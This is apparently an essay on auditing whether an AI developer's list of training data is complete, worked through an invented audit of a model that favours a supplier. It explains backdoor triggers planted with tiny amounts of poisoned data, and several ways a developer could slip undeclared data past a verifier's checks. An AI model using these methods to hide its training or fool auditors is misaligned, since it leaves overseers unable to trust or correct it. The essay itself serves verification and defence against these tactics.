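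The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, more than 30 companies received them because they had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the Commission didn't name the recipients. An auditor therefore can't look up whether a client was among them.

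The EU may adopt stricter rules. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) describes a European Commission consultation that closed in November. The options under consultation included record-keeping duties, independent audits, and a legal presumption that a developer used certain content unless the developer shows otherwise.

### Testing the model for a particular text

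An auditor who suspects that the list omits a particular text can use membership inference to guess from the model's outputs whether the text was in its training data. The test usually measures whether the model predicts the text unusually well. It takes little compute and often requires only query access.

The difficulty is in knowing what counts as unusual. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, define the false positive rate of such a test as

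$$\mathrm{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \mathrm{Train}(D_0)}\big[\,T(f,x) \in S\,\big]$$

where *x* is the text, *D*<sub>0</sub> is the training data without it, *f* is a model trained on *D*<sub>0</sub>, *T* is the test score, and *S* is the range of scores that the tester treats as proof of use. To calculate the rate, the tester would have to train models on *D*<sub>0</sub>. An outsider doesn't know what is in *D*<sub>0</sub> and couldn't afford to train a large model on it repeatedly.

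Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from text that the model can't have seen, such as articles written after its training ended. But newer articles mention different people and events, so a test that merely separates old text from new can seem to detect training data. Comparing a published article with its author's unpublished drafts avoids that problem. However, other people quote and summarise published articles, and a model may have learned from those quotations and summaries without training on the original. In an audit, they could be in the listed data.

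A negative test result can't prove that a text was absent from the training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) found that a model's memory of a passage is strongest just after it trains on the passage and gradually fades. Suppose a test detects 20% of the texts a model trained on and has a false positive rate of 1%. If the prior probability that the model trained on a text was 20%, a negative result would lower it only to 17%. A source can also influence a model without leaving any recognisable text to test for, as happens in subliminal learning. And the auditor can test only for texts that someone has thought of.

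Zhang and colleagues describe three sounder ways to prove use. The first requires the owner of the data to prepare in advance by adding something random to it, known as a canary. For example, a news publisher could put a random nine-digit number in each article. Later, the publisher ranks all the possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the publisher counts only the top *k* of *N* possible numbers as evidence, the false positive rate is at most

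$$\mathrm{FPR} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

because a model that never saw the article has no reason to favour the number the publisher happened to draw. The publisher doesn't have to test all billion numbers. If the real one beats 999 random alternatives, the probability of that happening by luck is at most 1 in 1,000.

The second way is to watermark the data before publication, which works on a similar principle. The third is to get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which it would be very unlikely to do by chance. An auditor who extracts such a passage should first search the listed data for it, because a listed document may quote it. If the passage isn't there, the list is incomplete. Failing to extract anything doesn't show that the list is complete.

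### Checking a claimed training record

A more direct check is to train a model on the listed data and compare it with the deployed one. In the invented audit, the deployed model showed the habit at a rate two points above the retrained average. Given the training noise, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −3 to 7 points, so a missing dataset could have added up to seven points to the rate. A missing dataset that was redundant with sets A and B might not show up in the comparison.

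Choi and colleagues point out that a government that routinely retrained large models in full would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Their alternative, Proof-of-Training-Data, lets a verifier check the developer's own record of the training:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every document and combines the hashes into a seed, which determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
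2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The verifier recalculates the seed and confirms the starting weights and data order.
5. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that came just before it.
6. The verifier looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints and repeats the training for those segments.

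The seed in the first step is

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

where *H* is the hash function, *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d<sub>a</sub>* are the documents, *s*<sub>rand</sub> is a random number the developer chooses, and ∘ joins the pieces together. Changing a single character in one document produces a different seed, and with it different starting weights and a different data order. This makes it impractical for a developer to train on one dataset and later invent another that would have led to the same model.

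The memorisation test in the fifth step compares the model's error on a training passage *d* with its average error on passages *d′* that the developer kept out of training:

$$M(d,W) = \mathbb{E}_{d'}\big[L(d',W)\big] - L(d,W)$$

Here *L* is the error and *W* is the checkpoint. *M* should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped data that it claimed to use. The fourth and fifth steps together use about 1.3% of the original training compute when the verifier samples 1% of the data.

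The memorisation test can't detect undeclared data, the problem an auditor cares about most, because the verifier has no copy of it to test. Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters in 18 segments and secretly added 5% extra data from GitHub to one of them. The memorisation test showed no difference, but the weights changed more than usual in that segment, and retraining it revealed the discrepancy.

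Retraining segments takes much more compute, because each of the 18 is nearly 6% of the whole run. Suppose a developer put undeclared data in three segments and the auditor retrained four at random, using 22% of the original compute. The auditor would miss all three 45% of the time. The auditor can choose better by looking for large weight changes, but a developer could hide these by skipping as much declared data as it added. The memorisation test might then detect the skipped data.

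Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses modest additions to a few segments, so it can't yet rule out an inserted backdoor. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. The verifier needs the developer's confidential data and weights, as well as hardware that can reproduce parts of the run.

Later researchers have tried to make such proofs stronger or reduce the resources they require. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes cryptographic systems that certify the training calculation itself, some without revealing the data. One of these, zkDL, takes up to a second per update for a model of only 10 million parameters. A 2026 proposal for frontier models relies on dedicated hardware. Another system from 2026 saves full checkpoints and replays random parts of the run, which requires substantial resources from both the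 developer and the verifier.

### A tamper-evident record of training

Liu and Sharma's own method, released in September 2026, produces the record during training. At every step, a program running beside the training code records fingerprints of the data batch and of the model's weights before and after the update. It signs each entry and includes a hash of the previous one, so altering an entry later breaks the chain of hashes. Once the entry is fixed, a random draw decides whether the program replays the step to check it, so the developer can't know in advance which steps will be checked.

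If the program replays a fraction *p* of the steps and every replay of a false step exposes it, the probability that *k* false steps all escape is

$$P(\text{undetected}) = (1-p)^k$$

Liu and Sharma replayed 1% of training steps in their tests. At that rate, a developer who added undeclared text to 300 steps would go undetected 5% of the time, but one who needed only 10 steps would go undetected 90% of the time. Catching the second developer with 95% probability would require replaying 26% of the run. The proven bound is weaker for someone who alters the weights in a way the fingerprint doesn't capture. In tests on a 100-million-parameter model, though, the fingerprint also detected weights that the researchers had optimised to evade it.

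The record also contains a hash of every run of consecutive tokens of a set length. An auditor can hash a passage in the same way and look it up. Unlike membership inference, this gives a definite answer, but only for that exact wording, because a paraphrase of a listed review would have different hashes.

An auditor who has the training data and the final weights can confirm that the run used the declared data and that a given passage wasn't in it. An auditor who has only the final weights can do just the second check, and one who can only query the model can do neither. Checking that the list is complete requires both the data and the weights, because the auditor has to match every batch in the record to a listed document. A batch without a match shows that the list is missing something, even if the developer keeps the batch's contents secret.

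The method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs. These overheads are modest for a small model, but nobody has yet shown what they would be for a frontier model. The developer bears most of the overhead, and the verifier can check the record as it arrives without storing all of it.

The record's security depends partly on an obfuscated program that the developer runs but supposedly can't forge. Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent eight hours to produce a false record that would pass, and it didn't succeed, but they didn't commission a professional security audit. A more basic limitation is that a developer has to start the record before training. The client in the invented audit has already trained its model, so a witness could cover only a new one.

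### What lists leave out

Even a perfect record of one training run may omit much of what shaped the model. Liu and Sharma make no claim about the starting weights, so a record of fine-tuning doesn't cover the data used to train the original checkpoint. Proof-of-Training-Data covers that earlier data only if the record goes back to the random starting weights.

European summaries have the same gap. A company that modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added, names the original model, and links to that model's summary if there is one. If the original model entered the EU market before August 2025, its provider has until August 2027 to publish a summary. Even then, the provider may leave out information that is unavailable or disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as it states and justifies the omission. If the client in the invented audit had fine-tuned an older checkpoint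 from another company, the auditor could follow the links correctly and end up at a model with no list of training data.

Reinforcement learning leaves a different kind of gap in the list. Developers often use a separate reward model, which learns from human ratings and then scores the main model's answers. The main model never trains directly on those ratings, so its data list may omit them even though they influence everything it learns from the scores. A list of documents would also omit the reward that contributed to OpenAI's goblins and any errors in the scoring code.

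The table compares what the European Commission requires in a public summary with what an auditor would need.

| Source | Required in the EU summary | What the auditor should request |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Its name and a link to its summary, if it was already on the EU market | The exact file, its hash, and the list of data behind it |
| Text from other AI models | The models' names if they are on the market, otherwise information about them | The model versions, prompts, and rules for filtering the output |
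| AI models that clean or enrich data | Nothing | The models, their instructions, and what they removed or changed |
| Human labels and ratings | A narrative description | The ratings and the instructions the raters received |
| AI feedback in reinforcement learning | The same as for text from other AI models | The reward model, its training data, and the scoring code |
| Customers' data for specialised fine-tuning | Nothing in the section on user data | The data, or confirmation that the audited model never used them |

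The auditor should ask about every row, even when the client believes the answer is "none". A client who built the training set from a folder of text files may not think of the model that wrote some of them as a source.

### What the audit report should include

At a minimum, a reader needs the following information to judge whether the list is complete:

- the files the auditor treated as the list, with their hashes, and who supplied them
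- the stages of training that the list covers, and any sources the auditor knows are missing
- the evidence for completeness beyond the client's word, and the smallest omission it would probably have revealed
- any records or access that the auditor requested and didn't get.

In the invented audit, the client supplied the list and signed a statement that it was complete for fine-tuning. The only independent evidence for that statement comes from retraining on the listed data, which can't rule out a missing dataset that added as many as seven points, or a larger one that duplicated A and B. The auditor has no tamper-evident record and no list of the data used to train the starting checkpoint. Retraining began from that same checkpoint, so it couldn't have revealed the influence of the checkpoint's own training data, which the auditor should report as a known unlisted source.

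## Whether a small unattributed share can rule out a hidden source

A small unattributed share doesn't rule out a hidden source with a large effect, because a behaviour can depend on several causes at once. A fire, for example, needs both a match and oxygen, and removing either one prevents all of it. The client in the invented audit argues that the reviews (set A) and forum posts (set B) explain 22 of the 28 percentage points, so a hidden source can't have had much effect. That would follow if each cause contributed a separate share of the behaviour.

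Training data can combine in the same way. Suppose the starting checkpoint had learned from unlisted data to rely on the website that published the reviews. Removing A and B lowers the recommendation rate from 28% to 6%. Removing the earlier training instead might lower it from 28% to 8%, because A and B would then have much less effect on the model. The unattributed share would still be 21%, yet 20 of the 28 points would depend on a hidden source. Such a source could exist even if the unattributed share were zero.

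### Three exclusion claims

The client's sentence, "no hidden data source drove this behaviour", is ambiguous. An auditor who signs it could be making any of these claims:

- No other item in the listed data had an effect above *x* points.
- No unlisted source had an effect above *x* points.
- No hidden source contributed at all.

Here an effect is the drop in the behaviour measure when the auditor removes one source and leaves everything else in place.

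Without A and B, the rate is 6%, with a confidence interval that reaches about 8%. Since a rate can't fall below zero, removing one more listed item as well can't lower it by more than about 8 points. But while A and B are present, removing an item that they depend on could lower the rate by far more. To support a claim about the other listed items, the auditor has to remove them from the full data, singly and in groups. This may be expensive, but the auditor has everything needed to do it.

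The auditor can't remove unlisted sources, so a claim about how much they contributed needs a different kind of test. Showing that no hidden source contributed at all is even harder. Training noise prevents an auditor from measuring an effect as exactly zero, so the evidence has to come from what went into the training, not from measured behaviour.

### Why the unexplained variation can be zero

The unattributed share of the variation looks like a more rigorous figure, because it comes from many models trained on random subsets of the data. However, those experiments vary only the listed data. If *S* is the subset used in one run, the simplest model of the recommendation rate is

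$$m(S) = h + g(S) + \varepsilon$$

where *g*(*S*) is the effect of the listed data, ε is training noise, and *h* is the effect of an unlisted source that is present in every run. The variance between runs is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(m) = \mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

The hidden source drops out of the equation because it is constant and so has no variance. If an attribution method predicts *g*(*S*) perfectly, no variance remains unexplained after correcting for noise, whether *h* is zero or accounts for the whole behaviour.

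Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model with a reward model that favours the supplier, and this alone produces a recommendation rate of 28%. The listed documents move the rate between 27% and 29%, depending on which half of them the auditor draws. A method that predicts all of this variation has an unattributed share of 0%, even though the hidden reward model causes the entire habit.

If the hidden source interacts with the listed data, *h* is no longer constant, but the attribution method will credit the interaction to the listed data. In the trusted website example, the reviews would get high scores because adding or removing them changes the rate, while the earlier training that makes them persuasive stays fixed.

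A dataset that the client left off the list doesn't add to the unexplained variation either, because none of the retrained models have seen it. For the same reason, it can't account for the 6% that remains after the auditor removes A and B. Where to look for a hidden source therefore depends on where it entered.

| Unlisted source | Present in the retrained models? | Where its effect could appear |
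|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning dataset missing from the list | No | The gap between the audited model (30%) and the retrained average (28%) |
| Data behind the starting checkpoint | Yes | The 6% that remains without A and B, or the apparent effects of A and B |
| Reward model or scoring code reused in retraining | Yes | The same places as for the checkpoint |

### Comparing the audited model with retrained ones

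An auditor looking for a missing dataset should compare levels instead of variation, as in the earlier check that compared the audited model with models retrained on the listed data.

Suppose the auditor trains eight new models for this comparison. They again average 28%, but with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, where the earlier calculations assumed 2. Estimates of spread from so few models often differ by that much. The one-sided 95% upper bound on what unlisted sources added is

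$$h_{\max} = (y - \bar m) + t\, s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{n}}$$

where *y* is the audited model's rate, *m̄* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the *n* retrained models, and *t* is 1.895 for eight models. The gap of 2 points plus a margin of 6 points gives a bound of 8 points, which is over a quarter of the audited model's 30%.

Retraining more models would barely lower the bound. If the average and the spread stayed the same, 20 models would give a bound of 7.3 points, 100 would give 7.0, and an unlimited number would give 6.9. The 1 under the square root represents the audited model's own training noise, which the auditor can't average away because there is only one audited model. If its training run happened to come out 5 points low, a hidden dataset that added 7 points would leave a gap of only 2.

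The comparison is much better at ruling out large omissions than small ones. Suppose the auditor initially saw a 20% chance of a missing dataset that added 12 points. A gap of 2 points would lower that probability to about 1%. If the suspected dataset added 6 points instead, the same gap would lower the probability only from 20% to about 12%.

The bound also applies to the net effect of everything missing from the list. If one unlisted dataset added 12 points and another subtracted 10, the gap would be 2 points, although both datasets had effects above the bound. A mistake in reproducing the training procedure could hide a difference in the same way.

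The client could lower the bound by rerunning its original training pipeline. Automated pipelines sometimes pull in data that nobody remembers to list, and a rerun would include it. If eight reruns also averaged 30% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the auditor would be comparing two averages, and the bound would fall to 4.6 points. With 50 models in each group, it would be 3.0 points. This tests for accidental omissions, but a client who wanted to hide a dataset could leave it out of the reruns.

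### A source inside the starting checkpoint

Comparing levels can't reveal the influence of a checkpoint that all the models share, but the auditor can ask the checkpoint the 1,000 purchasing questions before any fine-tuning. If its answers already favour the supplier, the auditor has found part of the cause. If they don't, the checkpoint may still contain something that takes effect only after fine-tuning, such as a tendency to rely on a particular website.

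Auditors could also fine-tune a different developer's checkpoint on the listed data. A much lower rate would suggest that the original checkpoint matters, though the two checkpoints differ in many ways. A similar rate would be reassuring only if the checkpoints had no relevant source in common. That is hard to assume, because research on subliminal learning has found that a model can pick up a trait from apparently unrelated data.

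Early experiments suggested that such traits pass only between models with the same starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, the order and content of the pre-training data, and the models' size and architecture, and found that the teacher and student didn't need to share any of these for a trait to pass between them. Two unrelated checkpoints could therefore have acquired the same preference from text generated by the same model, and swapping one for the other wouldn't remove the preference.

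Researchers disagree about how widely this applies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It notes that researchers have reliably produced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. An auditor should therefore ask which fine-tuning technique the developer used.

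LoRA also makes one kind of inspection easier, because the added weights contain everything the model learned in fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies inherited traits directly from those weights by comparing them with directions that represent words in the base model. This method doesn't need the data that carried the trait, so an auditor could use it to look for the effect of an unlisted fine-tuning dataset. But the added weights contain only the change from the base model, so the method would miss a preference the base model already had.

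### A source that wasn't needed

The comparison also fails if a hidden source could have produced the behaviour alone but the listed data could too. Suppose the client fine-tuned the audited model on an unlisted set of sales scripts. The rates might be as follows:

| Fine-tuning data | Recommendation rate |
|---|---|
| A, B and the sales scripts | 30% |
| A and B, without the scripts | 28% |
| The scripts, without A and B | 26% |
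| None of them | 6% |

The auditor has measured the first, second and fourth rates. From these, the scripts appear to have added 2 points, which is correct if the question is what would have happened without them. But the scripts would have added 20 points if A and B hadn't been there. The scripts' Shapley value, which averages over both orders, is 11 points.

Lawyers and philosophers call this overdetermination. If two fires merge and burn down a house, and either would have destroyed it alone, neither was necessary, but it would be odd to conclude that neither contributed. Similarly, the sales scripts weren't needed for the habit, but they pushed the model's weights in the same direction as A and B on every step that used them. Konrad and Kuschnig describe the equivalent problem within a dataset as masking, which an analyst can solve by removing groups of observations. The auditor can't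 do that here because the masked group isn't in the auditor's data.

A client who read that no hidden source was needed might delete A and B, rerun its usual pipeline, and find that the model still recommends the supplier on 26% of questions.

The auditor can test for this by retraining on the listed data without A and B while the client runs its own pipeline without them. If the pipeline includes the sales scripts, the client's result will be about 26% and the auditor's about 6%, a gap too large to miss. The auditor should watch the client's run or carry it out on the client's machines, because a client hiding the scripts has a reason to remove them first.

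### Behaviour that the questions don't reach

All these comparisons depend on the behaviour measure. Suppose a hidden source taught the model to recommend the supplier whenever a question mentions a particular port, and one purchasing question in 10,000 does. About nine in ten random samples of 1,000 purchasing questions would include no such question. If a sample did include one, the answer would change the recommendation rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

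An attacker may need very little data to create such a trigger. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) cites earlier research in which corrupting 0.01% of the training data was enough to insert a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. More retraining can't reveal the backdoor if none of the questions contain the cue.

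Whether a hidden trigger counts as a cause of "this behaviour" is debatable. It doesn't if the behaviour is the 30% rate on these 1,000 questions. But readers of the client's sentence will probably think it covers purchasing advice in general, which the evidence doesn't. The auditor could add questions about unusual products, places and customers, but couldn't cover every possible trigger.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

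An auditor who can't rule out a hidden source can still make a weaker claim. For example, the auditor can calculate how strong a hidden source would have to be to overturn the finding, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis.

This is most useful when the auditor can't retrain the model and has to compare existing ones. Suppose the client has 50 earlier versions of its model, and those trained on more supplier reviews recommend the supplier more often. The reviews may not be the cause, because those versions may also have been trained on more unlisted sales material. In a retraining experiment, the auditor prevents a systematic link between a hidden source and the choice of data by choosing the subsets at random, but the data for these 50 versions wasn't chosen that way.

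Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, propose a measure called the robustness value. It is the share of the remaining variation that a hidden factor would have to explain, both in the suspected cause and in the outcome, to reduce the estimated effect to zero. The calculation needs only two numbers from an ordinary regression table:

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right), \qquad f = \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{df}}}$$

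Here *t* is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities estimated. If the regression on the 50 versions gave a *t* of 4 with 46 degrees of freedom, the robustness value would be 44%. Unlisted sales material that explained less than 44% of the remaining variation in both the number of reviews and the recommendation rate couldn't account for the whole association.

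Cinelli and Hazlett's example uses a survey of refugees from Darfur. People injured or maimed in attacks had more favourable attitudes towards peace than others from the same villages. The estimated difference was 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a robustness value of 13.9%. For the result to lose statistical significance, a hidden factor would have to explain only 7.6% of the residual variance in both injury and attitudes.

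Whether 13.9% is reassuring depends on how strong a hidden factor could plausibly be. The researchers argue that gender was probably the most important factor in who was harmed within a village, because the attackers targeted women for sexual violence. A hidden factor as strong as gender would explain at most 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% in harm, which isn't enough to eliminate the effect. A factor three times as strong would leave about a third of the estimate, which would no longer be statistically significant.

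An auditor who uses set A as an informal benchmark can wrongly conclude that no hidden source as strong as A could explain the result. Cinelli and Hazlett show that such comparisons can fail because the hidden factor also distorts the estimate of the benchmark's strength. They simulated a case with no real effect and a hidden factor exactly as strong as the observed one. The informal comparison left an effect of 0.31 after allowing for the hidden factor, while their formal bound correctly gave zero. They also warn that a weak benchmark makes a result look more robust than it is, and they reject any universal threshold for a good robustness value.

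More data don't solve the problem either. In a tutorial for their software, *sensemakr*, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett point out that standard errors shrink as the sample grows, while the bias from an omitted factor stays the same. A *t*-value can therefore mislead readers about a factor's strength. In an example from Cinelli and Hazlett, a *t* of 200 means that a factor explains nearly all the remaining variation with 100 degrees of freedom, but less than 0.5% with 10 million.

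The main limitation for an audit is that the robustness value only concerns differences between versions. A hidden source that affected all 50 versions equally would explain none of those differences, so it wouldn't bias the estimated effect of the reviews. But it could still have raised every version's recommendation rate. Sensitivity analysis can therefore support the claim that the reviews mattered, but it can't put an upper bound on how much a constant source contributed.

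### Searches and certificates

The other option is to prove a limited claim about the listed data, such as "no set of 50 documents outside A and B was needed for this behaviour". Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem in linear regression, called robustness auditing. They look for the smallest number of observations whose removal would reverse a study's conclusion.

Checking every group of observations quickly becomes impractical. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that checking every group of 10 observations out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per group. Most researchers therefore search for influential groups without trying them all. If such a search finds a decisive group of 110 observations, the smallest decisive group has at most 110, but it may be much smaller. Ruling that out requires a certificate, which is a proof that no group below a certain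 size is decisive.

Researchers in two published studies presented the smallest group found by an incomplete search as the smallest possible. A study of incarceration in the American South reported that reversing its result would require removing at least 19% of the data. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) found that removing a group of less than 6% was enough. A study of whether dictatorships exaggerate their economic growth reported at least 5%, and Freund and Hopkins found a group of about 3%.

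Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, later produced a certificate for the growth study, proving that removing 0.7% or less of the observations would not reverse the conclusion. Searches had by then found a group of 2.8% whose removal would reverse it. The exact minimum lies between those figures and is unknown. For one regression in a study of cash transfers, the search and the certificate gave the same minimum, 5 of 4,543 observations.

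Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that the same method applies to data attribution. If the auditor replaces the study's conclusion with a model's prediction for one new case, the certificate shows how many training examples someone would have to remove to change that prediction. But their method works only for linear regression, and on one processor core with 64 gigabytes of memory it can handle about 30,000 observations and 1,000 variables. For a narrower class of problems with a single variable of interest, Konrad and Kuschnig can find the most influential group exactly, which proves that no other group of the same size has more influence. Their algorithm found the most influential 100,000 of a million observations in under 200 milliseconds.

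A certificate is easier to obtain when observations are independent and extreme values are rare. Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, proved that under these conditions ordinary regression is stable when someone removes a small fraction of the observations. The economics datasets were fragile because they did not meet these conditions. In the cash-transfer study, many of the decisive observations were 5 or 10 standard deviations above the average, and some were more than 20. In the growth study, the decisive observations came from a few countries and years. A regression method that limits the influence of extreme values made both results more robust. The text used to train language models is full of near-copies and unusual documents, so I would not expect it to meet the proof's conditions.

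Certificates for neural networks are much more limited. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, wrote an entire training run as one optimisation problem, including every change an attacker could make to the data. Solving it gives the worst possible attack and a proof that no attack could do more. They tested this on models with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. In one test with 100 examples, the software found the exact worst case within an hour only when the attacker changed five labels or fewer. The proof also holds only for one set of starting weights and one data order.

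Ghitu and Wicker can certify language models, but only if the developer trains them in a particular way. The developer divides the training data into separate shards, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote on every token. Changing one document can affect only the model trained on its shard. The vote is therefore safe against *k* changes if

$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1$$

where *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub> are the votes for the leading token and the runner-up. Each change can take one vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If 70 of 100 models vote for one supplier's name and 20 for another's, the lead is 50 votes, and no 24 documents could have decided the result.

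The certificate covers documents that nobody has listed, as long as they were among the data divided into shards. In that respect it is better than anything else an auditor can get from the trained models. But a hidden source with 25 documents in different shards could exceed the limit in this example, and the certificate doesn't cover a checkpoint that all the models share. It also shows only that the documents weren't needed for the answer. Ghitu and Wicker certified an AI agent's choice of tools against changes to as much as 0.5% of the dataset, and stretches of eight tokens in models trained on human preferences. Running so many models for each answer is slow, and the method can't certify a single model already trained in the usual way, such as the client's.

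### When an exclusion claim is reasonable

An auditor who required absolute proof to exclude anything could never report a negative finding. Doctors and engineers routinely exclude causes while accepting that they may have missed an effect too small to matter. To go undetected, a hidden source with a large effect on the client's model would have to be absent from the list, leave little trace in the comparison of levels, and be missed by a search that finds most planted sources of its kind. If those checks have different weaknesses, passing all of them is good evidence against such a source.

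The best case for accepting an exclusion claim requires the following:

- The claim states a size, which the auditor chose before seeing the results, and the upper bound is below it.
- Training records connect the audited model to the listed data, from the random starting weights onwards.
- The list includes reward models, scoring code, and the sources behind any text that other models generated.
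- The comparison of levels gives a small gap both with and without the suspect data.
- The test questions cover the situations in which readers will apply the claim.

An auditor can justify the claim that no hidden source contributed at all if training from the random starting weights on the listed inputs alone reproduces the audited model's weights exactly. This test requires the developer to have kept the random seeds, data order and code, and to have hardware that repeats calculations exactly. Any unlisted data that contributed to the original run would have changed the weights, even if it was redundant and had no visible effect on behaviour. An exact match also rules out unlisted data that affects behaviour only on rare triggers, because the comparison doesn't depend on test questions.

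This result wouldn't depend on the unattributed share. An auditor who had traced only 10% of the behaviour to particular documents could still exclude an unlisted source, because the remaining 90% must come from something on the list. Without such a match or a complete list, even tracing 99% of the behaviour would not exclude one.

The invented audit doesn't meet these conditions, so it doesn't support the sentence the client wants to publish. The client has no list of the data behind the starting checkpoint, and the comparison was made only with A and B present. The audit does support the claim that unlisted fine-tuning data probably didn't raise the rate on these 1,000 questions by a net of more than 8 points.

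## Setting the threshold for disclosure

In the invented audit, 6 of the 28 percentage points remain unexplained, and the auditor can't rule out a hidden source. The client would presumably like the report to leave them out. A disclosure threshold settles this in advance by fixing how large an unattributed share can be before a report has to mention or investigate it.

### Always publishing, or only above a limit

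Readers benefit most if auditors always publish the unattributed share. Readers can then compare audits, apply their own limits, and see whether the share grows from one model to the next. The policy mainly disadvantages developers that agree to an audit. A developer with a published share of 21% may look worse than a competitor that never hired an auditor, and some readers will mistake the 21% for an estimate of hidden data.

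A threshold spares clients this comparison and keeps reports readable. An audit might cover 200 behaviours, each with its own unattributed share, and few readers want a paragraph on every one. But when a report omits a share, readers can't tell whether it was small or never measured. Clients who know the threshold also have a reason to argue for whichever denominator brings the share below it.

Auditors can avoid much of this conflict by disclosing more in the full report than in the public summary. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report, while outsiders get a shortened or redacted version. Illinois has chosen a similar arrangement for the annual audits it will require from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The full report can then include every unattributed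 share, and the threshold only determines which shares the summary mentions and which the auditor investigates. The summary should state the threshold and how many shares fell below it.

### The estimate or its upper end

If the limit were 25% of the behaviour, or 7 of the 28 points, the estimate of 21% would pass. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 29%, so the true share could easily be above the limit. The auditor should compare the limit with the upper end of the interval:

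$$U + t\,\mathrm{SE}(U) \le L$$

Here *U* is the estimated share, SE(*U*) is its standard error, *L* is the limit, and *t* is 2.3 for the ten models in this audit. The upper end is 29%, so the result fails.

An auditor who looks only at the estimate will too often be misled by chance. If the true share were 26%, an auditor who trained five models on each version of the data would get an estimate below 25% almost 40% of the time, but the upper end of the estimate's interval would be below 25% less than 3% of the time.

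The stricter test also fails some results that should pass. With a true share of 20% and the same ten models, the upper end would fall below the limit only about a quarter of the time. With 20 models for each version, that would rise to about 85%, so the client has a reason to pay for more training runs. In the invented audit, using that many models would lower the upper end to 24.7%, just inside the limit, if the averages stayed the same.

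### A fixed percentage

The best argument for a single percentage is that everyone knows it beforehand and nobody can adjust it to suit a result. When financial auditors plan an audit, they similarly set a level of materiality, the size of error that could reasonably influence readers' economic decisions. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), the British version of the international standard, gives 5% of pre-tax profit as an example for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit organisation, but leaves the choice to the auditor's judgement.

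For a manufacturer with a profit of £10 million, materiality set at 5% of profit is £500,000. The auditor then plans the work around a lower figure, called performance materiality, to leave a margin for errors that are individually small or go undetected. A companion standard, the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), requires the auditor to record every error that isn't clearly trivial and to judge the errors both singly and together. Three uncorrected errors of £200,000 in the same direction would together exceed the limit, although none would alone. If the total approaches materiality, the auditor has to consider changing the audit plan, because undetected errors might push it over the limit. The same reasoning supports testing the upper end of an unattributed share.

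Under the same standard, an error below the limit can still be material because of its nature. It might increase managers' bonuses, hide a change in a trend, involve a party related to the company's management, or suggest fraud. A training audit needs a similar exception. If the supplier had paid someone to place favourable documents in the training data, readers would want to know even if the documents added only one point.

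The comparison with accounting is imperfect because errors in accounts are sums of money that can be added together, whereas the separate effects of redundant sources such as A and B don't add up to their joint effect. Most errors on a financial auditor's list also have a known or estimated amount, and the company can correct them by changing its accounts. The unattributed share is what remains after a model auditor has failed to find a cause, so the client has nothing specific to correct.

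A fixed percentage can also penalise a client for solving the problem. If the client deletes A and B and trains a new model, the recommendation rate falls from 28% to 6%. The next auditor finds no known source for the 6%, so the unattributed share rises from 21% to 100%. If the client instead adds more favourable reviews, the rate might rise to 40% but still be 6% for a model trained without A, B and the new reviews. The unattributed share would then be 15%, below a 25% limit, even though the model would be more biased.

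### A limit based on harm

A limit in percentage points avoids that problem, and the auditor can set it according to the damage the behaviour could do. Six unexplained points matter more in advice about medicines than in advice about stationery. If a model answers *N* questions a year, each extra recommendation costs the buyer an average of *c*, and readers would tolerate a total loss of *H*, the limit is

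$$L = \frac{H}{N \times c}$$

With 50,000 purchasing questions a year, an average cost of $200 and a tolerable loss of $700,000, the limit is 0.07, or 7 points. The estimate of 6 points is within this limit, but the upper end of its range, 8 points, exceeds it, as was the case with the 25% limit.

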